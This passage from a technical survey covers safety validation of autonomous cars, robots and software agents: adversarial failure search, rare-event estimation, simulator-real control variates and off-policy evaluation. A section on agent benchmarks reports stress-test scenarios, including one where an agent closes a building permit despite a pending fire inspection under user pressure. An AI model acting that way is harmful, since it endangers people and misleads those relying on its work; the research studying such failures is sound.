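where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b$ is the maximum braking (5 m/s²), $\tau$ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds) and $d_{\min}$ is 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the adversary must leave 10 metres. If it pulls in at 20 metres per second, it must leave 32.5. Collisions in which the adversary accelerates into the car from behind never count.

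After training, a genetic algorithm replayed the adversary's successful manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, keeping and recombining the most dangerous ones. This combination found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone with the same testing budget. The tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator with a single adversary. Another drawback is that the rule discards collisions that follow a slightly unfair manoeuvre, even those a competent driver would have avoided.

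### Finding different failures

A search can spend its whole budget on small variations of one failure. Looking only for the likeliest failure makes this worse, because the answer is a single run. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tried instead to sample from all failures in proportion to how likely they are. If $v(s)$ is the probability of eventually failing from state $s$, the tester should choose disturbance $x$, which leads to state $s'$, with probability

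$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\,v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

Suppose another driver accelerates with probability 0.01, and the chance of a collision is 0.5 if the driver accelerates and 0.001 otherwise. The overall chance of a collision is then $v(s) = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.006$. The tester should make the driver accelerate with probability $0.005/0.006 \approx 0.83$. This still produces common failures most often, but it also produces less common ones.

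Computing $v(s)$ means working backwards from the collisions through every state. In their experiment, each vehicle had 900 possible states, so two vehicles had 810,000 combined states, which is manageable, but five had about 590 trillion. They therefore solved the problem for each pairing of the tested car with one other vehicle and trained a neural network to combine the answers. This method found more failures than the three sampling methods they compared it with, in both the two-vehicle and the five-vehicle scene.

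Sorting failures afterwards also helps engineers decide what to fix. Humeniuk and colleagues converted each run into a sequence of events, such as "the adversary cuts in, then brakes", and grouped similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures of each driving system to about 12 patterns.

### Failures that belong to the simulator

Simulated searches can find failures that would never happen on the road, because of some flaw in the simulator, and can miss ones that would. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, proposed using a cheap proxy only as a guide to where to test the system of interest, the target. Their ideal score for a candidate scenario $x$ is

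$$\alpha(x) = \hat\mu(x) + I(x),$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ predicts how badly the target will fail and $I(x)$ is higher for scenarios unlike those already tested. The prediction comes from a model fitted to the few target runs so far. Nearby proxy results then adjust it by a statistical technique called control variates, with a weight that falls to zero if proxy and target are unrelated. In practice, the method first picks the most novel candidates, keeps those with a high enough predicted severity, and tests a varied handful of them on the target.

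Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many failures as random sampling and competing search methods across four tasks. Only one of the four targets was a physical machine acting in the world:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Driving (nuPlan) | open-loop playback | closed-loop simulator |
| Grasping a can (SIMPLER) | simulator | the same kind of simulator with different visuals |
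| Following speed commands | simulated quadruped | real four-legged robot |
| Detecting vehicles (KITTI) | synthetic images | recorded real images |

The KITTI task is a component test, since no vehicle uses the detections to drive. On the real robot, the new method and its closest competitor each had only 30 tests, repeated twice. About 60% of the new method's tests and 50% of the competitor's were failures, and only the new method found the most severe ones. But many of these failures were artefacts of the physical test setup, because the robot came near the cardboard boxes around the test area and its obstacle avoidance stopped it.

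The printed results for nuPlan are more modest than the headline. There 32% of the method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for the best competitor and 21–23% for random sampling. The proxy didn't raise the number, since the method found slightly more failures (35%) without it, though they were a little less varied. Open-loop and closed-loop scores were only weakly correlated in the regions where the planner failed, at about 0.15. On KITTI the correlation was about 0.5 and the proxy helped much more:

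| Version of the method (KITTI) | Share of tests that failed | Variety of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Without the proxy, same number of samples | 14% | 0.79 |
| Without novelty or varied selection | 32% | 0.48 |
| Novelty only | 11% | 0.91 |

Variety here means the average distance between failing scenarios. Without the diversity terms, the search found more failures, but they were more alike. The number of failures is therefore not enough to rank search methods. The distance is also only as meaningful as the numbers used to describe a scenario, because two scenarios can differ widely in those numbers and still expose the same fault.

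### When a search finds nothing

Adaptive stress testing found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The tests also don't support an ordinary estimate of the failure rate, because the search selected them for their results rather than at random.

*Part-X* divides the space of scenarios into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It classifies a box as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest robustness is above zero. Suppose the lowest predicted value in a box is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A pessimistic estimate at the 95% level is $0.8 - 1.96 \times 0.2 \approx 0.41$, so the box counts as safe. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is −0.18, and the algorithm tests the box further or splits it. Finally, it estimates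 the probability that failures exist and the share of the space they occupy.

These guarantees are probabilistic and depend on the statistical model. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the system always responds the same way to the same scenario, and that its robustness changes smoothly except at occasional jumps. If the fitted model is too smooth, the search could still miss a narrow failure region between the tested points. The share of the scenario space in which the system fails also differs from the probability that it fails. Low sun on a wet road might fill a tenth of the space but make up only one drive in 500.

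Such a guarantee covers only the scenarios that the chosen numbers can describe. A standard test in which the car ahead brakes might vary only the two cars' speeds, so no search over it will include roadworks. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) draws its scenarios from US crash reports instead. A language model shortened each report, turned it into a simulator scenario and adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together. Of 1,911 reports with a readable description, only 235 involved movements that were easy to reproduce in the simulator, and 214 of those took place at intersections. The model also rewrote crashes that the simulator couldn't reproduce, so the scenarios are plausible variations on real crashes rather than reconstructions.

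### What one carmaker uses

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at an established carmaker and asked which methods they could use. Sixteen of the papers were about generating critical scenarios. The company already used techniques similar to the method in one of these papers, which generates progressively rarer and more dangerous traffic situations to estimate a failure probability. It was also working on techniques similar to several other methods, including the use of reinforcement learning to control surrounding traffic. The practitioners saw promise in training a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions, but were not doing it.

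They especially valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its braking and acceleration. Such tests exclude the unavoidable collisions discussed above and examine the car near its limits, where differences between versions are clearest. They were more doubtful about altering individual pixels in camera images, since real cameras might never produce such pictures. But they took seriously a study of misleading patterns on pedestrians' clothing, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss people.

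The main obstacles were practical. Engineers could not freely modify many of the company's scenarios because they were recordings, the company's tools did not yet support large-scale searches, and realistic scenarios needed too many parameters. Nobody had settled how much coverage is enough, and only one of the 17 papers addressed the question. These opinions come from one company and concern papers chosen for end-to-end driving systems, so adoption elsewhere may differ.

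### Generating tests for software agents

For an agent built on a language model, a scenario consists of a task, a set of tools and a user who may apply pressure. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) generated such scenarios automatically. Experts wrote seven examples for each of 16 types of risk. A language model then produced 100 more of each type, and automatic filters selected 60 of these for quality and variety. With the experts' examples, this gave $16 \times 67 = 1{,}072$ scenarios. Each scenario specifies a safe and a risky way to proceed, which plays the same role as the safe distance in driving.

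In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit whose summary wrongly lists all inspections as complete. The agent checks the records and sees that a fire inspection is still pending, but closes the permit after a simulated user presses it to hurry. Across 12 agents, judges rated an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. Like the 18% for ACAS X, this figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke failures. The tools were also simulated, and one model, GPT-5.4, expanded the scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge.

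Automatic testers of agents also produce false alarms. *SpecOps* (2026) describes simpler testers, also built from language models, that reported errors in their own test scripts as bugs in the agent. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) guards against faulty tests by requiring that a reference solution passes each test and that doing nothing fails it. A separate agent also reviews each test for shortcuts and missing requirements.

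*ProbeAgent* then checks whether a failure comes from the agent's general behaviour or from the particular task. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report, the program writes new tasks that also require a saved file, such as a database query with a different output format. The program attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour if the error recurs in at least two thirds of three or more such tasks, and to the original task if it never recurs.

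Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and control code and grouped them under 536 descriptions, such as planning a tool call but never making it. Human annotators checked a sample and accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures. But each description covers just over two failures on average, so the list is far less condensed than the dozen patterns for each highway driver. Agents may fail in more varied ways than cars on a two-lane road, or the grouping may be too strict.

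## Estimating how often the system fails

A search for failures produces examples, but a regulator deciding whether to license a driverless car also needs to know how often it fails. O'Kelly (2021), in *Accelerated Risk Assessment and Domain Adaptation for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines a robotaxi that is never legally liable for an accident but is rear-ended every day at the same four-way stop. Few people would choose to ride in it. The failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$, or $P$ for short, includes such collisions regardless of who is at fault.

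### Counting failures

The simplest estimate comes from drawing runs at random from the operational domain and counting. Suppose $n$ independent runs produce no failure at all. If the failure probability is $P$, the chance of that happening is $(1-P)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $P$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

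because $\ln(1-P) \approx -P$ when $P$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A software agent that completes 300 tasks without deleting a file outside its project folder may still do so in one task out of a hundred.

Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than bounding it. The share of failures in $N$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. Dividing by $P$ gives the relative error $\varepsilon$, and solving for $N$ gives

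$$N = \frac{1-P}{P\,\varepsilon^2},$$

a formula that Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, use to explain why testers need something better than counting. For a relative error of 10%, $N$ is about $100/P$, which is enough runs to see about 100 failures. At one failure in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. Better systems are therefore harder to measure.

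### The mileage argument and Waymo's record

The same arithmetic works per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were then dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

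Measuring the death rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. In 2016, such distances seemed out of reach for any test programme.

Waymo has now driven about as far as the smaller figure. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence about injury crashes, which are common enough to count. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance, for example, Waymo's cars had 180, and chance would change that number by only about 13 in either direction.

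The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would only just show that the cars are no worse, and a single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The 82% figure for injuries also may not hold for deaths, because a car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions, which make up most injury crashes, and be no better than people at avoiding the rare high-speed ones.

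#### Matching the exposure

A city robotaxi should be compared with human drivers on the same kind of road rather than with a national average. Ideally the city, time of day and weather should match too. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways, and do half their driving on each, for an average of 2.5. A robotaxi that stays on city streets and has 3 per million looks 20% worse than the human average, although it is 25% better than people on the same streets. Comparing injury crashes is also more reliable than comparing all collisions, because people often don't report minor ones, whereas a driverless car's sensors record them.

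#### Software updates

The rule of three also assumes one fixed system, but companies update their cars' software while accumulating such a record. If the newest version has driven only 5 million miles without a death, the rule gives an upper bound of 60 deaths per 100 million miles for that version. Counting the older miles as well assumes that the updates made nothing worse.

A running total can hide a change in the crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles over 260 million miles, and then an update doubles the rate for the next 10 million. The overall average rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. Separate counts for each version would show the change, but each would be based on fewer miles.

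### Importance sampling

Simulation makes miles cheap, but counting failures in simulated miles is just as inefficient. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in the operational domain and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ changes nothing:

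$$P = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\} = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so the tester can estimate $P$ by

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

A scenario drawn 50 times too often gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero for every scenario in which the system can fail.

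The ideal $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to how likely they are. Every run would then fail and have weight $P$, so a single run would give the exact answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can do this, because it requires knowing $P$ in advance. Practical methods try to approximate the ideal $q$.

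#### A hundredfold saving that can go wrong

Suppose 1% of scenarios are hazardous, the car fails in one in 10,000 of those, and it never fails in the rest. The overall failure rate is then one in a million, and estimating it by counting failures across all scenarios takes 100 million runs for a relative error of 10%. A tester who runs only the hazardous scenarios and multiplies their failure rate by 0.01 gets the same relative error with 1 million runs, a hundredth as many.

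Now suppose the other 99% of scenarios are not perfectly safe, and the car fails in one in a million of them.

| Scenarios | Share | Failure rate | Contribution to $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 per million |
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 per million |

The true rate is 1.99 per million. The tester still reports 1.0 per million, with the same standard error of 10%, because that error is calculated from the tester's runs, none of which was an ordinary scenario.

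One remedy is to always draw some of the tests from ordinary traffic. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, draw a fixed share $\epsilon$ this way and the rest from scenarios that a neural network predicts to be dangerous. They point out that this mixture is certain to eventually reach every failure state.

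That may take a long time, though. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a budget of 1 million runs includes about 100,000 ordinary ones, which would probably contain no failure. By the rule of three, the ordinary scenarios could still be failing 30 times in a million, which is thirty times the tester's estimate for the whole domain. If they fail once in a million, even the best division of runs between the two groups needs about 30 million runs for 10% error, compared with 50 million for plain counting. The tester gets the hundredfold saving only if there is some other good reason to believe that the ordinary scenarios are safe.

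### Learning which traffic is dangerous

In practice, testers don't know in advance which scenarios are hazardous, so O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn the sampling distribution. The method starts with ordinary traffic, runs a batch of simulations and selects the most dangerous few per cent. It then shifts the distribution towards the conditions that produced them, and repeats. Finally, the tester draws a fresh sample from the learned distribution and applies the weights.

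The scenario had six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the five surrounding cars. About 500 numbers described each scenario. Most were settings of those networks, which varied how aggressively the surrounding cars drove. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, roughly how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they carried on as they were, fell below a threshold.

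The learned distribution boxed in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. For one of the two driving systems tested, O'Kelly and colleagues give these estimates, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| Threshold | Counting, 1.3 million runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs | Counting, 100,000 runs |
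|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At a threshold of 0.15, importance sampling cut the standard error roughly in half, which would otherwise take about four times as many runs. At 0.20, where dangerous events are less rare, it brought no benefit. At 0.19, its estimate was about 2.5 standard errors below the one from 1.3 million runs. The gap may be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the learned distribution gave too little probability to some kinds of danger.

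The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000). Using those runs for plain counting as well would have given a more precise answer at every threshold in the table. The method makes more sense for rarer events, or when engineers want a supply of realistic dangerous scenarios anyway.

The choice of safety measure also affected the result. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions. Sideswipes were therefore common among the most "dangerous" runs.

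### Reaching rare failures in steps

Multilevel splitting avoids having to guess the shape of the dangerous region. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If $f(x)$ is a safety score such as the minimum time to collision, and failure means $f(x) < \gamma$, the tester sets levels $L_0 = \infty > L_1 > \dots > L_K = \gamma$ and uses

$$P(f < \gamma) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(f < L_k \mid f < L_{k-1}\big).$$

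A failure probability of one in 10,000 might be split into four steps, each with a probability of one in ten. By the formula for counting, each step needs 900 runs for a relative error of 10%, and the four errors combine to about 20%. The four steps need 3,600 runs in total, while plain counting needs 250,000 for the same precision.

Real savings are smaller because the runs at each level are not independent. The computer discards the safest scenarios, replaces them with copies of the others, and randomly changes the copies. It accepts these changes according to how likely the new scenario is in ordinary traffic, and only if the scenario stays below the current level. If the changes are too small, the copies remain similar and may all show the same kind of failure.

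#### OpenPilot

Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in what they described as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system. They ran it in the CARLA simulator on a highway with five other vehicles, and varied the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and the behaviour of the other drivers. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds.

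About one run in 10,000 failed, which at 20 metres per second is about one failure every 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). With the same number of runs, splitting gave estimates with up to ten times less variance than counting failures, though counting was more efficient for events more common than one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network to generate scenarios like the failures they had found, and used it for importance sampling. This cut the variance about a hundredfold compared with counting, even after they gave counting extra runs to account for the splitting stage.

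The reference value for these comparisons came from 160,000 random runs. At this rate, those runs contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 25%. A larger uncertainty is how well the simulation matches real driving. Most cars with OpenPilot had radar, which CARLA could not simulate, and Norden and colleagues left out the feature that disengages the system when the driver looks away. They acknowledge that their estimate is unbiased only if the model of traffic and weather is right.

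The failures fell into four groups, according to whether there was direct sun or rain and whether the vehicles' speeds were similar or very different. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly reported great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but its best guess of that position had also moved forward. The planner made too little allowance for the uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither part had failed badly alone, and Norden and colleagues argue that testing them separately could not have exposed the problem.

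#### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard levels with a gradual penalty. At stage $k$, they draw scenarios with probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x)-\gamma)\big).$$

With $\beta_0 = 0$, the scenarios are drawn from ordinary traffic. As $\beta_k$ grows, scenarios that stay above the failure threshold become less likely, until nearly all draws are failures. Because the penalty is smooth, the method can use the slope of $f$ to steer scenarios towards failure. A neural network also reshapes each stage's distribution to look like a standard bell curve, which makes neighbouring stages overlap more and the ratio between them easier to estimate.

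In theory, the method's advantage over counting grows in proportion to $1/(P \log^2 P)$, so it should help most when failures are very rare. The results below are mean squared relative errors over ten trials, with the same simulation budget for every method. A value of 1 means the typical error is as large as the failure probability.

| System | Failure probability | Counting | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
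|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 0.000016 | 0.241 | 0.542 | 0.095 |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 0.000023 | 1.104 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 0.00024 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| AttentionAgentRacer | 0.000025 | 1.087 | 1.021 | 0.229 |
| WorldModelRacer | 0.0000095 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.122 |

The new method did best in every test, but its advantage over counting ranged from about 2.5 times to more than 100 times. On the hill-climbing task, splitting did worse than counting because the failures lie in a thin, twisted region where small random changes rarely lead to another failure. No single figure describes the speed-up from any of these methods, because the speed-up depends on the shape of the system's failure region.

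The last two rows compare agents that drive a simulated racing car from images. Their average rewards are almost identical, at 903 and 899, with standard deviations of nearly 50. But AttentionAgentRacer, which has the slightly higher average, has a disastrous run (a reward of 150 or less) about 2.6 times as often as the other agent. Systems with similar average scores can therefore fail at different rates, even when the scores come from closed-loop runs of the whole system.

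### Dense reinforcement learning

The tester can also choose during the run when to make the surrounding traffic difficult. This makes weights a serious problem, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose that at every step where the tester interferes, the weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The variance of the run's weight is about 1 after three such steps and about five billion after a hundred, when a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate.

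Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), trained background vehicles that drive as people do except at critical moments, when they interfere. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment in the training data is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Yang and colleagues call this the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful states from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so the network learns from a much shorter sequence in which most steps matter.

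Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added to what it perceived. They report that the trained vehicles made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in naturalistic traffic, without biasing the estimated crash rate. The estimate still depends on the recorded human driving used to build the naturalistic traffic, because they weight each manoeuvre by comparing its probability with that baseline. Evaluating a new driving policy from old logs uses weights of the same form, but those are based on comparing the actions of two policies instead of two kinds of traffic.

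### Unbiased active testing

So far the tester has drawn scenarios from a distribution. Often the tester instead has a fixed pool, such as 10,000 recorded situations, and time to test only a few hundred. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) studied how to use the results so far to choose the next item and still get an unbiased estimate of the average over the pool.

A plain average of test results is biased when the tester favors scenarios likely to fail. Suppose the car fails two of the ten scenarios in a pool, so the true failure rate is 0.2. The tester picks each of those two with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.025. After one test, the expected value of the plain average is 0.8. Weighting a failure by $1/(10 \times 0.4) = 0.25$ corrects the expected value to $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$.

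With several tests the pool shrinks as the tester uses it up, and the choice probabilities change after each result. At the $m$-th of $M$ tests from a pool of $N$, there are $N-m+1$ items left, and a uniform choice would give each of them the probability $1/(N-m+1)$. Let $r_m$ be that probability divided by the one with which the tester actually chose the item. The weight is then

$$v_m = \frac{(M-m) + (N-M)\,r_m}{N-m}.$$

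If the choice was uniform, $r_m = 1$ and the weight is 1. If the tester checks the whole pool, so that $M = N$, every weight is also 1, which is correct because the plain average is then exact. The formula requires a random choice with known probabilities, so a tester who always takes the most suspicious item has no valid weights.

The best probability of choosing each test item is proportional to its expected loss, which a second model, the surrogate, has to predict. Kossen and colleagues found that the surrogate should differ from the system under test. When they used an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose its tests, the estimate was less accurate than with random choice, because the classifier was confident about some of its worst mistakes. A group of separately trained networks worked much better, cutting the labels needed for a given precision to about a quarter on two standard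 image datasets and about half on a harder one. Kossen and colleagues also gave every item a minimum probability, to prevent a badly wrong surrogate from producing huge weights.

These were tests of classifiers, and each test required one label. For a driverless car, a test would be a whole run in a simulator or on a track, and the same weights would apply. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that research on active testing typically counts only the resources used for labelling. Ignoring the rest is reasonable when a test takes an afternoon on a track, but less so when it takes seconds on a computer. The estimate also describes only the scenarios in the pool. If the car fails once in a million scenarios, a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no failures.

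### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

All the simulated estimates above inherit the simulator's errors. Control variates use real runs to remove those errors on average, and simulated runs to reduce the noise. Suppose a tester has $n$ scenarios with both a real result $F_i$ and a simulated result $G_i$, and another $k$ scenarios with only a simulated result $G'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

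$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} G'_j.$$

The two simulated averages have the same expected value, so they cancel in expectation, and $\hat\mu$ is right on average however inaccurate the simulator is. If the $n$ paired scenarios are unusually easy, the simulated results on them will be unusually good too, and the formula corrects for this.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value of $\beta$ for this setting. The variance of the estimate is

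$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}(F) - \frac{2\beta}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(F,G) + \beta^2\,\frac{n+k}{nk}\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{k}{n+k}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2\right),$$

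where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance by 81%, which is worth about five times as many real runs. A correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%.

#### Driving and walking robots

Luo and colleagues used 138 real drives through intersections, simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, and 781 further simulated drives. For the average distance to the nearest vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. Adding the simulated drives reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, so the 138 paired drives were as informative as 807 real drives alone. Such a high correlation is unusual, and is probably largely due to the simulator reconstructing the same scenes and running the same driving policy.

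For a four-legged robot following speed commands, by contrast, the correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the 200 real tests to train a small network that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the command. With 50 tests for training, the correlation rose to 0.62. They state that testers without simulation would have needed 38% more real tests, but this figure leaves out the tests used for training. Judging by the variances they report, the saving is about 6%.

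#### Robot arms

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms picking up and placing objects, with 60 real trials in each experiment. They were concerned that the confidence intervals usually used with control variates can be too narrow, because the variance is estimated from the few real runs and that estimate may be too low. In one experiment, which used a second simulator setting in place of reality, these intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

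Their own method fixes $\beta$ at 1 and uses intervals that are valid for any number of runs. These cautious choices reduce the savings. With a correlation of 0.72, the formula above predicts a saving of nearly half of the real trials, but they saved just over a quarter. In a second experiment, with a correlation of 0.59, they saved about 20%. In a third, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not help at all. The third experiment used the same robot and policy as the second but left out the most difficult of the four starting positions. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder, but it could not predict the smaller differences among the other three.

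#### Using results from earlier versions

Pairs are not always available. A new software version has few real runs, while its predecessors have thousands on other roads. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a network on all this older data to predict the result from a description of the scenario, and use its predictions in place of the simulated results. The correction term uses only runs of the current version in the domain of interest, so outdated predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. This solves part of the problem with software updates, because the old miles help without anyone having to assume that the new version is as good as the old.

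In their test of this idea, each of five earlier versions of a driving policy had 1,000 scored runs, and the current version had 200, plus 257 unscored scenarios. The variance of the estimate fell by 38.4%, as if the current version had about 325 scored runs. This test used closed-loop simulation rather than real driving. When they moved a policy from the United States to Germany, the variance fell by 15–20%, but they were estimating displacement error on recordings, which is a poor guide to driving. They also used 5,000 simulated attempts at stacking blocks to make an estimate from 100 real attempts more precise, although the simulated attempts came from a different policy.

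#### The limit for rare failures

Most of these results concern averages such as a distance or a success rate. The formulas also apply to a failure probability, which is an average of ones and zeros. But a car that fails once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly not fail in 138 real runs, so the tester cannot measure how well simulated failures predict real ones. By the rule of three, a car that has completed 1,000 real runs without a failure could still be failing up to three times in a thousand in ways that the simulator does not reproduce, and a billion more simulated runs would not lower that bound.

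## Estimating a new policy's performance from logs

Developers often have thousands of recorded runs of a system's old version and few or none of the new one. Off-policy evaluation uses these logs to estimate how well the new version would perform on average, without running it. The logging policy is the one that produced the recorded runs, and the target policy is the one the tester wants to evaluate.

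Open-loop scoring uses the same logs as off-policy evaluation but measures only how closely a planner's actions match the recorded ones. A new planner that brakes half a second earlier than the old one at every crossing gets a poor open-loop score, but it may well hit fewer pedestrians. Off-policy evaluation is meant to estimate how many pedestrians the new planner would hit on average over many runs, whereas counterfactual evaluation concerns what would have happened in one particular run, such as whether yesterday's collision would have occurred if the car had braked earlier.

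### Weighting whole runs

The oldest approach is importance sampling, with two policies in place of two distributions of traffic. Let $h_t$ be everything the system has observed and done up to step $t$, $\pi_0$ the logging policy and $\pi$ the target policy. Under the target policy, a run $\tau$ of $T$ steps has probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = E(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $E(\tau)$ is the product of the environment's own probabilities, for how the run starts and how the street responds to each action. This factor is the same under both policies, so it cancels in the weight:

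$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

If $Y_i$ is 1 when logged run $i$ violated the specification and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,Y_i.$$

Because $E(\tau)$ cancels, the tester needs only the probabilities with which each policy chooses its actions, not a model of pedestrians, roads or weather. The tester must still assume that the environment will respond to the new policy as it did during logging.

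For example, a car might decide once per approach whether to brake early or late. The old version brakes early 80% of the time and late 20% of the time, and the new version does each half the time. In 1,000 logged approaches by the old version, 8 of the 800 with early braking and 10 of the 200 with late braking ended in a violation. The weights are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for early braking and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for late braking, so the new version's estimated violation rate is $(8 \times 0.625 + 10 \times 2.5)/1000 = 3\%$, compared with the old version's observed rate of 1.8%.

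### The horizon problem

Real runs contain many decisions, so their weights become as erratic as those for simulated traffic. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time and the target policy always picks the first. A 20-step log matches the target's choices with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. A matching log has a weight of about a million, and every other log has a weight of zero.

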